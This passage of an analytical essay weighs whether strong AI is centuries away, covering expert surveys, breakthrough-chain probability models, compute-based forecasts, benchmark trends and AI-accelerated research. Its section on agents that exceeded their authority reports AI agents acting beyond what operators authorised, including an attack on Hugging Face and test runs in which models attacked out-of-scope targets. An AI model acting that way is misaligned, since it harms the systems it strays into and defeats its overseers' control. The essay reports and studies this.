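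Better sampling would show more accurately what researchers believe but wouldn't make their beliefs reliable, and the record of past forecasts gives little reason to think that AI experts can predict when milestones will be reached. Muehlhauser suspects that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because less than 10 seems too soon and more than 50 seems overconfident. If he is right, a median of 18 or 24 years may partly reflect guesses by researchers who don't know. His own 70 per cent range in 2016 ran from 10 to 120 years.

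Disagreement among experts supports the same conclusion. The 2026 review cites a Forecasting Research Institute question on whether AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent or less. They had much the same public evidence, so the difference must come largely from how they interpreted it.

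Forecasts over a few months are easier to check. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted what METR's 80 per cent time horizon would be at the end of the year. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the best AI system completes four times out of five. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast for December was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a new model. One such case can't show that the panel's long-range dates are also too late, but it gives no reason to think they are too early.

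### How many still say centuries

None of these surveys reports how many researchers expect strong AI to take centuries. The closest figures are the probability that HLMI comes after 2110 or never, about 20 per cent in the 2023 answers, and the probability of no agreed AGI before 2100, 20 per cent in the 2026 panel. These probabilities could mean that a fifth of researchers are sure strong AI is more than a century off, or that nearly all of them allow a one-in-five chance of it. In Muehlhauser's older poll, a few very late answers pushed back the average dates, which suggests a small group with firm views and a larger one with some doubt.

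Hanson's estimate rests on about fifteen informal guesses, and Brooks's date of 2200 is a single guess. A sceptic may reasonably disregard surveys as guesswork, but would then have to disregard these two estimates as well.

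## Modelling a future that waits on many breakthroughs

Many AI researchers expect strong AI within decades or even years, although they think it needs a fundamental breakthrough. Whether needing many breakthroughs means waiting centuries depends on how many are missing, how long each takes and whether people can work on them at the same time. A small probability model shows how much each of these factors matters. Its inputs are illustrative, because nobody knows how many breakthroughs strong AI needs or how fast they will come.

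### Ten breakthroughs

Suppose each breakthrough arrives at random, after an average of 20 years of work. In any year, the people working on it have about a 5 per cent chance of success, however long they have been trying.

If strong AI needs ten breakthroughs that take 20 years each on average, and nobody can start on one until the one before it has arrived, the average wait is 10 × 20 = 200 years. To finish within 50 years, researchers would have to average five years or less per breakthrough. A single breakthrough might easily come that quickly, but ten in a row would hardly ever average that pace. Researchers would make 2.5 breakthroughs in 50 years on average. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for the number of random events in a fixed period, the chance of ten or more is about 0.03 per cent, or one in 3,600.

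This is the best case for the distance premise. The chance of strong AI within 50 years is far below the 16 per cent in the earlier example with a constant yearly chance, because quick and slow breakthroughs tend to average out over a chain of ten.

If people can pursue all ten breakthroughs at once, each has a 91.8 per cent chance of arriving within 50 years, so the chance that all ten do is 0.918^10, or about 42 per cent. With ten teams at work, the first success takes 20 ÷ 10 = 2 years on average, the next takes another 20 ÷ 9, or about 2.2 years, and so on until one team is left, which needs another 20 years on average. These waits add up to about 59 years.

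That calculation assumes ten full teams. If one group must divide its time among the ten problems, shifting its effort to the remaining ones as it solves each, the average wait is again 200 years. *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018), an essay sceptical of early AGI, points out that money can't simply enlarge the field if talented researchers are the bottleneck. Real research probably falls between the two cases, because some ideas depend on earlier ones and others don't.

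### Doubt about the number

The calculations so far use ten as the number of breakthroughs required. Suppose instead that a forecaster gives an 80 per cent probability to ten, 10 per cent to three and 10 per cent to one. The breakthroughs still have to come one after another.

| Breakthroughs needed | Average wait | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten, one after another | 200 years | 0.03% |
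| Ten, all pursued at once | 59 years | 42% |
| Three, one after another | 60 years | 46% |
| One | 20 years | 92% |
| 80% on ten, 10% on three, 10% on one, in sequence | 168 years | 14% |

The average wait falls only from 200 years to 168, and the median is still about 174. But the chance of strong AI within 50 years rises from 0.03 per cent to 14 per cent. Almost all of that 14 per cent comes from the two possibilities that the forecaster thinks unlikely. So the forecaster can believe that strong AI is probably more than 150 years away and still have to accept about a one-in-seven chance that it arrives within 50.

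To bring that chance below 1 per cent, the forecaster would have to be almost 99 per cent sure that ten breakthroughs are needed, if they split the remaining doubt evenly between three and one. They would also have to be confident that the breakthroughs must come one after another. If they were certain that ten are needed but gave a 10 per cent chance that people can pursue them all at once, the chance of strong AI within 50 years would be about 4 per cent. The pace matters too. If each breakthrough took five years on average, ten in sequence would probably all arrive within 50 years.

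A sceptic can object that the 10 per cent weights are arbitrary. *Thoughts on short timelines* criticises people who give AGI a 10 per cent chance within ten years because they feel clueless. The same reasoning would give 10 per cent each to advanced nanotechnology, a major nuclear catastrophe and a complete breakdown of the financial system. Anyone who does this for enough events ends up nearly certain that something extraordinary will happen. With ten independent events, the chance of at least one is 65 per cent.

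That is a good objection to using 10 per cent as a default. Cutting the weights on three breakthroughs and on one to 1 per cent each would reduce the chance of strong AI within 50 years to about 1.4 per cent. But the forecaster would then be claiming 98 per cent confidence in a count that nobody knows how to make. The essay put the chance of AGI within ten years, a period that runs until late 2028, at no more than 1 or 2 per cent.

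### Forecasting from past failure

One way to avoid counting breakthroughs is to forecast from how long people have already tried. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since heard only how much effort was going into the field and that nobody had built AGI. He asked what that person should have believed in 2021.

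Davidson began with Laplace's rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule, applied to AI, treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. After 64 failures, it gives a one in 66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson thought this was far too high, because the rule implies that the researchers of 1956 had an even chance of building AGI in their first year.

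He therefore lowered the chance of success in that first year, using other ambitious technologies as a guide. He favoured a chance between one in 1,000 and one in 100, with one in 300 as his central value. In his model, one in 300 means that AGI has an even chance of taking more than 300 years from 1956. Even so, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4 per cent.

By the same formula, after 64 failures, the chance of still having no AGI after another *m* years is 363 ÷ (363 + *m*). The median arrival date is therefore 363 years after 2020, but there is a 12 per cent chance of AGI within the first 50 years. A forecast of several centuries again comes with a substantial chance of early arrival, this time because nobody knows how hard the problem is.

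Davidson also tried counting trials by research effort instead of years. A trial is then a fixed percentage increase in either the total work done so far or the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems. Both had been growing fast, so he expected unusually many trials in the years to 2036. His central estimates rose to 8 per cent when he counted researchers' work and 15 per cent when he counted computing power.

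He combined these approaches, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. With more conservative or aggressive inputs, the estimates ranged from 1 to 18 per cent for 2036 and from 5 to 35 per cent for 2100. His central estimate therefore left an 80 per cent chance that AGI would come after 2100 or never, which supports the distance premise much more than the surveys of researchers do. But he deliberately left out everything people had learned about AI from building it, including what they had learned from chatbots.

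Davidson also calculated in advance that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his estimate for 2036 would drop to 4.6 per cent. But he argued that the record of failure can't by itself justify a figure much below 5 per cent. To go lower, someone would need to have had good reason to think, before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

He then tested what happens if AGI requires many separate achievements. With his central inputs, requiring 100 of them raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 6.9 per cent. The estimate rose because he kept the chance of success in the first 100 years the same. Needing 100 achievements makes success in the early decades very unlikely, so more of that chance falls in the later decades, including the present ones. He also made no assumption about how many achievements were already complete, so the model allowed for the possibility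 that only one remained.

The ten-breakthrough model gives such a different answer because it assumes that all ten are still missing. The distance premise needs that assumption too, because strong AI could require many breakthroughs in total and still be close if researchers have already made most of them. Davidson wrote that modelling uncertainty about the number of requirements was perhaps the most interesting way to extend his work, and the mixture of ten, three and one is a very crude version of that.

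### Replacing breakthroughs with computing power

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, took a different approach in her 2020 draft report on transformative AI (TAI), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that she treated computing power as the main bottleneck, which let her forecast something measurable instead of a series of unknown ideas.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes the method. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, using comparisons with biology called "anchors". One anchor was the computation a human brain performs. The most extreme was the computation performed by every animal brain throughout evolution, about 10^45 operations, compared with about 10^23 for training GPT-3, the most advanced language model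 of 2020. She then estimated how quickly the computation available for training would grow, counting better algorithms as extra computation because they get more out of each operation. In her model, transformative AI becomes feasible when the available computation reaches the amount required.

Cotra's median date fell in the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten, this now looks about twenty years too late, although the method held up surprisingly well. Cotra had expected effective computation to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

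Most of the error came from algorithms, which became about three times as efficient each year instead of improving by about 30 per cent, as the model assumed. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image-recognition programs and warned readers that this was the part of her model she had "spent the least time thinking about". The choice of anchor mattered little by comparison. According to Astral Codex Ten, keeping only the most plausible anchor would have barely changed the result.

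According to the retrospective, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research criticised Cotra's model for using single values for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. He argued that ranges that changed over time would have shown more uncertainty. The model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those that Astral Codex Ten now considers typical. Fixing the number of missing breakthroughs at ten likewise hides uncertainty and can make an early date look almost impossible.

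The reply that computing power can't supply missing ideas also applies to Cotra's approach. Astral Codex Ten reports that progress since 2020 has mostly come from scale and measurable gains in efficiency, with no shift large enough to break the trend. That is some evidence against the need for many breakthroughs, but strong AI hasn't arrived, and reaching it could still require them. Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* accepts most of the specific criticisms but defends a more modest use of the model, which is to set limits on when strong AI might arrive.

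Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, February 2026), she said the software forecasts she had made a month earlier already felt "much too conservative". She gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would do all AI research without people by the end of the year, and thought this much more likely within three to five years. That milestone differs from the one in her 2020 report, so the dates aren't directly comparable, but she clearly expects advanced AI much sooner than she did then.

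Some newer models are based on what AI can do rather than on brains. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's original model used the length of coding tasks that AI can complete to estimate how much computation an "automated coder" would need. An automated coder is an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would sooner dismiss its human programmers than stop using it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave two of the project's forecasters' median dates for this as mid-2028 and mid-2030. An automated coder falls well short of strong AI, but it could affect how quickly any remaining breakthroughs come.

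### Obstacles nobody has seen yet

Forecasts of this kind can include only known obstacles. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 essay, argues that some problems show their full size only as people solve parts of them. Engineers can't learn how a driverless car copes with windblown rubbish until it can stay in its lane. After cars had driven millions of miles, their makers ran into problems such as pranksters putting traffic cones on the bonnets and a car driving into wet concrete. Similarly, cancer researchers developed drugs that attacked tumours, then found that a drug that worked for one patient failed for another, and that tumours mutated to evade treatment.

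On this view, AI's successes can make the goal look nearer than it is. People once assumed that a computer would have to master thinking to play chess, but the good chess programs they built could do little else. The essay concludes from GPT-4's good performance on a school biology exam that the exam required less reasoning than people had supposed.

This argument strengthens the distance premise in two ways. Researchers can't work on an obstacle before discovering it, so they have to tackle hidden obstacles in sequence even if they can work on all the known ones at once. Hidden obstacles are also a reason to distrust anyone who thinks only one breakthrough is missing, because that person may see only the nearest obstacle. If the forecaster cuts the weights on three breakthroughs and on one breakthrough from 10 to 5 per cent each, the chance of strong AI within 50 years falls from 14 to about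 7 per cent.

But adding hidden obstacles only to the long chain barely changes the chance of an early arrival. Suppose the forecaster moves half of the 80 per cent probability from ten breakthroughs to twenty. The average wait rises from 168 years to 248, but the chance of arrival within 50 years stays at about 14 per cent because it comes from the short chains. The forecaster can rule out an early arrival only if hidden obstacles are likely even when the goal looks close.

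The history of driverless cars suggests that unforeseen obstacles are likely, but not that they add centuries, and the essay itself expected AGI in decades. Supposed obstacles can also turn out not to matter. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, says that AI agents became good enough for substantial programming projects in late 2025, although he saw no progress on the abilities critics had called essential, such as continual learning. He also stresses that programming suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check whether the result works. An ability that proved unnecessary for programming may still be essential for strong AI, but forecasters can list too many missing abilities as well as too few.

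A related objection is that breakthroughs may get harder to find, since researchers tend to solve the easier problems first. If each of the ten took 20 per cent longer than the one before, the average wait for the whole chain would grow from 200 years to about 519. For the forecaster who allows that three breakthroughs or one might be enough, the average would rise from 168 years to about 425. The chance within 50 years would fall only from 14 to 13 per cent, because a short chain has few steps over which the difficulty can build up.

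Davidson's estimates based on research effort allow for some of this. He counts each 1 per cent increase in total research effort as a trial, so each trial takes more work than the last. When researchers have already put in 100,000 years of work, a 1 per cent increase takes another 1,000 years; after a million years of work, it takes 10,000. If the field stopped growing, breakthroughs would therefore come more and more slowly.

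### If AI speeds up the research

The average of 20 years per breakthrough also assumes that research continues at its present pace. AI might speed up research long before it becomes strong, and this is the most serious objection to the long chain. Suppose all ten breakthroughs are missing and must come in sequence, but after 20 years AI makes research four times as fast. The first 50 years then produce as much research as 140 years at the present pace (20 + 30 × 4). The average wait falls from 200 years to 65, and the chance of finishing within 50 years rises from 0.03 to 17 per cent.

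A smaller speed-up shortens the wait much less. If research only doubles in pace after 20 years, the average wait is 110 years and the chance of strong AI within 50 years is about 0.8 per cent. The speed-up could be this small because AI may take over only part of the work. Wiblin notes that programming is only part of AI research. If it took up half of researchers' time and AI made it instantaneous, research would go only twice as fast.

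Davidson later added this kind of feedback to Cotra's model. Astral Codex Ten reports that his 2023 revision moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox replaced the revised model's growth rates with more recent figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, it gave 2030. Both results depend on the assumption that computing power is the bottleneck, so they don't show how much AI would speed up the search for new ideas.

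*Thoughts on short timelines* argues that AI is unlikely to accelerate research greatly until it is highly intelligent. If so, AI's help may come too late to shorten the wait much. Suppose AI can make research four times as fast, but only after eight of the ten breakthroughs. The first eight still take 160 years on average and the last two take 10 instead of 40, so the total falls from 200 years to 170. In February 2026, Cotra thought AI was still worse than human researchers at judgement and creativity, but she no longer saw "any solid trend we can extrapolate" to rule out full automation of AI research soon.

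## Measured progress on the abilities said to be missing

Nobody knows how many breakthroughs strong AI needs, but anyone can compare what AI does now with the abilities that several researchers said it lacked when they wrote. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell listed four: a command of language and the common sense that goes with it, the ability to build new concepts on old ones, the ability to discover high-level actions for long plans, and control over what it spends its time thinking about. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) singled out humanlike common sense and wrote that self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions had proved much harder to build than many people expected.

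Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said in a 2024 interview that language models could not understand the physical world, keep a lasting memory, reason or plan. Marcus published five tests in 2022 and predicted that AI would still fail them in 2029. The tests require an AI to follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and convert mathematical proofs written in ordinary prose into a form that a computer can check.

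Lists of abilities that AI is said to lack can go out of date quickly. In a 2022 online exchange, a critic who put the chance of AGI by 2043 at zero said he had found no language model that could reliably tell what "it" meant in "The dog chased the cat but it got away" and a similar sentence. A reader tried both sentences on GPT-3, five times each, and reported ten correct answers. GPT-3 did worse on the critic's next test, which asked whether "the moon is made of green cheese, and cows chew cud" implies that the moon is made of green cheese. It often replied that the moon isn't made of green cheese.

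Karnofsky (2025) says in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that until about a decade earlier, it was easy to name simple things that people could do and AI couldn't, such as identifying an object in a picture. He argues that nobody can now write a stable list like this, because AI systems keep catching up on new tests sooner than expected.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to score the whole list. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Marcus is a co-author, so the test has support beyond enthusiasts. The paper takes ten broad abilities from a theory that psychologists built on a century of human testing, and makes each worth ten points.

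GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics. It scored 7 for on-the-spot reasoning, up from GPT-4's 0. Scores did not improve for speed, accurate retrieval of stored knowledge, or long-term memory storage, which means continuing to learn from experience. Both models scored 0 for long-term memory storage.

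In 2012, Hanson extended past progress and estimated that centuries remained. Applying the same method to this score gives a date of early 2029, since the score rose 30 points in 29 months and the remaining 43 points would take about 42 more months at that rate. This date deserves no more trust than Hanson's estimate, because it also assumes that progress follows a straight line. Long-term memory storage showed no improvement over the period, so under that assumption it would never improve.

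Critics object to adding the ten scores together because a system could score 90 and still be unable to retain anything it learns. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a score that penalises such gaps. Under the strictest version of that idea, which multiplies the ten scores, GPT-5 would get zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises Hendrycks and colleagues for using well-tested measures and saying exactly whom they compare AI with, but finds that they don't say whether a system passes if it needs a person to prompt it.

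That ambiguity matters because OpenAI defines AGI in terms of work, as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model probably marked the onset of AGI. A system could do much economically valuable work while scoring poorly on some of the ten abilities, or score well on all ten and still be unable to hold a job.

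### How six abilities stand

The four researchers' lists overlap enough to sort into six abilities. The table includes ARC-AGI-3, which tests abstraction with small games that have no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. It also includes an estimate from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* of how often AI agents finish tasks from the company's own researchers without help.

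| Ability | Who listed it | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | Russell, Mitchell, Marcus | GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing from Hendrycks and colleagues | Mostly |
| Abstraction | Russell, LeCun | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with standard software | Partly |
| Long-range planning | Russell, LeCun | The best models finish some of METR's week-long tasks | Only where a computer can check the result |
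| Continual learning | Russell, LeCun | GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage | No |
| Physical skill | Mitchell, LeCun, Marcus | Driverless taxis carry passengers, but Brooks knows of no robot that can take a parcel into a house | Mostly not |
| Reliability | Marcus | Agents at OpenAI finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided | No |

Most of the progress on language, abstraction and planning came from one family of methods. Companies trained language models on more and more data, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and gets a reward when it succeeds. So the six missing abilities don't necessarily each require a separate breakthrough.

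A sceptic can reply that AI gained the easy abilities first, and that the others remain because the methods that produced those don't suit them. That is plausible, especially for continual learning. But if continual learning, physical skill and reliability each need a new idea, only three breakthroughs are missing. In the previous section's model, three successive breakthroughs take 60 years on average. Strong AI as defined here doesn't even need physical skill.

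### Puzzles and mathematics

People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored about half of one per cent. In September, OpenAI announced a score of 99.9 per cent in *GPT-6 Astra* and declared the test saturated, meaning it can no longer separate good models from better ones.

The foundation's report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives two scores from the same day. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software for comparing models from different companies. It scored 99.9 per cent with software that uses features designed by OpenAI to manage what the model keeps in view as it plays. The gap between the scores therefore reflects the change in software, not progress over time, and only the lower score is fair to compare with other companies' results.

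The higher score is still informative, because customers use a model together with the software around it. Managing a model's context partly substitutes for memory, one of the abilities critics say is missing. Here engineers seem to have worked around a weakness without the breakthrough that would fix it. It is unclear whether they could do the same for a job, which lasts years rather than the length of a game.

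FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5 per cent when Epoch launched the set in July 2025, and that Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026. Epoch had corrected the problems and cut their number from 50 to 43 between those dates, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't account for most of the rise.

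Astra is less exceptional at software engineering. Epoch combines many tests into a single index of ability. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scores 170 on this index for mathematics but 164 for software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 for software engineering. A model can evidently be the best of its generation at mathematics without being the best at programming, which is a reason not to treat any one of these scores as a measure of general ability.

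### Longer tasks

METR's best-known measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy Lee (2026) reports that it rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, to 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

In January 2026, Cotra forecast in Planned Obsolescence that the best model would reach a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than 40. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If so, AI reached the top of Cotra's range early, though on a changed set of tasks,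 since METR added much longer ones in November.

The latest figures are much less precise than the earlier ones. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest. METR also has few very long tasks and has often had to estimate how long they take people.

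The choice of tasks also affects the results. When METR (2026) revised its set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. The estimated doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89, although no model had changed. Two months later, METR reported that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled their November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding in the full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

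In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin says he thinks the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects that METR's sample of human testers is small and unrepresentative, and that its tasks are unlike real jobs. The sampling problem could shift the estimates considerably, but it can't account for a rise of at least 600-fold, from 30 seconds to five hours or more.

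His second objection is stronger, and METR largely agrees with it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR's tasks are much "cleaner" than paid work, which usually involves other people and goals that no program can score. AI agents did worse on the messier tasks. Their performance also dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

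The November update tested this directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results from MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kapoor, who expects AI's effects to arrive slowly, welcomed the new tasks and said the failures didn't surprise him.

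### AI doing AI research

The better AI becomes at AI research, the more it could shorten the wait for the remaining abilities. The laboratories report rapid progress, but most of the figures are their own. OpenAI says that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate without help rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than they had in March on tasks half as long.

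The agents completed 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that agents still have trouble with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the nearest thing to an outside check. Anthropic let METR examine its internal data for about eleven weeks and interview some 15 staff. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the report's main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure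 could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, and saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months.

Outsiders can't check the most important part of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing what drives the speed-up would give others a road map for going faster. He also accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

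Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews. It is hard to reconcile with progress only doubling, unless much of the work gets no faster. If AI sped up 55 per cent of the work twelvefold and left the rest alone, the whole would go about twice as fast. Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them.

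METR got a more modest result when it measured the cost of progress. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People spend roughly $2,500 worth of work for each 1 per cent gain in speed, though METR calls this estimate very uncertain. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run, and the two best, both since superseded, gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent. For larger budgets, people were still cheaper. The easy gains had gone by then, because contestants had already made training more than 30 times faster.

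### The sceptics' case in 2026

In Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), LeCun still calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He wants systems that learn how the physical world behaves and use that knowledge to plan. If he is right, much of the progress measured above does not lead towards strong AI. But in 2024 he said that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, because he thinks researchers can build the alternative. His argument supports the claim that strong AI needs a breakthrough, but not the claim that it is centuries away.

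In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel titled *AGI is still a decade away*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, says that current agents lack continual learning, among other things, and that making them dependable will be slow. From his work on self-driving cars at Tesla, he concluded that each step in reliability, from 90 per cent to 99 and then to 99.9, takes about as much work as the one before. His ten-year estimate is long compared with a company's promise of AGI next year, but much shorter than two centuries.

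Marcus puts more weight on reliability. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), he argued that METR's graph meant much less than its admirers supposed. A comment on his *Misplaced panic over AI progress* explains why a 50 per cent success rate can mislead. That rate is very useful to a programmer who checks every result and keeps the good ones, but disastrous if the output goes straight to a customer. For that use, the commenter thinks a system must succeed between 95 and 99.9 per cent of the time. In 2024, Marcus gave two dates for AGI, and even the later one, 100 years away, falls short of centuries.

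*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technologist Ramez Naam, has the best data for this kind of argument. It compares METR's graph with figures from inside AI companies, looking at the length of task that agents can complete 80 per cent of the time. After allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks, Naam gets about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's tests are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters had predicted.

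If an agent were equally likely to fail in every minute of work, OpenAI's 46 per cent success rate on three-hour tasks would imply 80 per cent success on tasks of about 50 minutes. Naam's figure for 80 per cent success is only 16 minutes, so agents must fail many short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length. They probably misunderstand some requests. Mowshowitz finds in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's newest model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

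Naam also disputes how much AI is speeding up its own development. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but a company can also spend more on experiments or staff, so the two findings may be compatible.

Naam makes a good case against forecasts of superintelligence within a year or two, but that case doesn't show that strong AI is centuries away. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so even if the real-world horizon doubled only once a year, it would reach the level of today's benchmark estimates in about five years. That level is still far from strong AI, and the rate could fall further, but getting from Naam's figures to 200 years requires assuming that progress nearly stops.

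### Agents that exceeded their authority

In 2026, AI agents run by leading laboratories took actions on real organisations' computer systems that their operators had not authorised. The best-known incident was the attack on Hugging Face. The agents could do this without being strong AI, because it required only skill at a particular kind of work, access to the internet, and a poor grasp of the limits people had set or too little regard for them.

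OpenAI later built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task stays within its limits. By OpenAI's account, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off, the model attacked targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol. The two tests differ, so their results don't contradict each other, but good behaviour in one test evidently doesn't guarantee it in another.

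These incidents are evidence that safety problems can arise before strong AI does. The companies could still stop their agents and pause the work, and did, so the incidents are not examples of machine dependence. But someone has to notice that an agent has gone too far before anyone can stop it, and people are less likely to notice if they have also handed the checking to machines or have lost the skill to do it.

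### What benchmark trends cannot establish

Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that a computer can mark, and reinforcement learning works best on the same tasks. Scores can therefore rise quickly in mathematics and programming while judgement improves slowly or not at all. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) summarises a 2021 talk in which Mitchell called it a fallacy to assume that progress in one domain of AI is progress towards general intelligence. The METR results on judgement fit her warning, though models that write software, prove theorems and play unfamiliar games are much less narrow than the chess programs of the 1990s.

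Completing a list of abilities also would not rule out the hidden obstacles described in the previous section. Low scores are an equally poor guide to how long progress will take. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5 per cent in March to 62.7 per cent by September, in under six months. Continual learning could improve as quickly or remain unsolved for decades, and repeated scores of zero would be consistent with either.

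Benchmarks also measure only part of what matters for dependence on AI. METR can measure the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, but nobody can tell from the result whether a hospital has put that system in charge of something, or whether the hospital's staff could still do the work themselves.

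## Whether a distant risk can call for work now

Even if the sceptics are right that strong AI is probably centuries away, they still need the irrelevance premise to conclude that AI safety can ignore it for now. People defend that premise with four independent arguments: a harm in the far future counts for less, it is too improbable to plan for, nobody can do anything useful about it yet, and later generations will deal with it better.

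### Whether later harm counts for less

Economists compare harms at different dates with a discount rate, the yearly rate at which a harm's weight falls the later it occurs. Over long periods, small differences in the rate have large effects. A harm 200 years from now keeps about 0.3 per cent of its weight at a rate of 3 per cent a year, 14 per cent at 1 per cent, and 82 per cent at 0.1 per cent. At 3 per cent, one death today counts for as much as about 370 deaths in 200 years.

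If that is the right way to count deaths, the sceptic hardly needs another argument. Whether it is depends on why we discount. The usual formula, named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, adds two parts. The first allows for economic growth. If people in 200 years are much richer, an extra pound will do them less good than it would do someone today. The second, pure time preference, discounts welfare itself, so the same pain counts for less just because someone feels it later.

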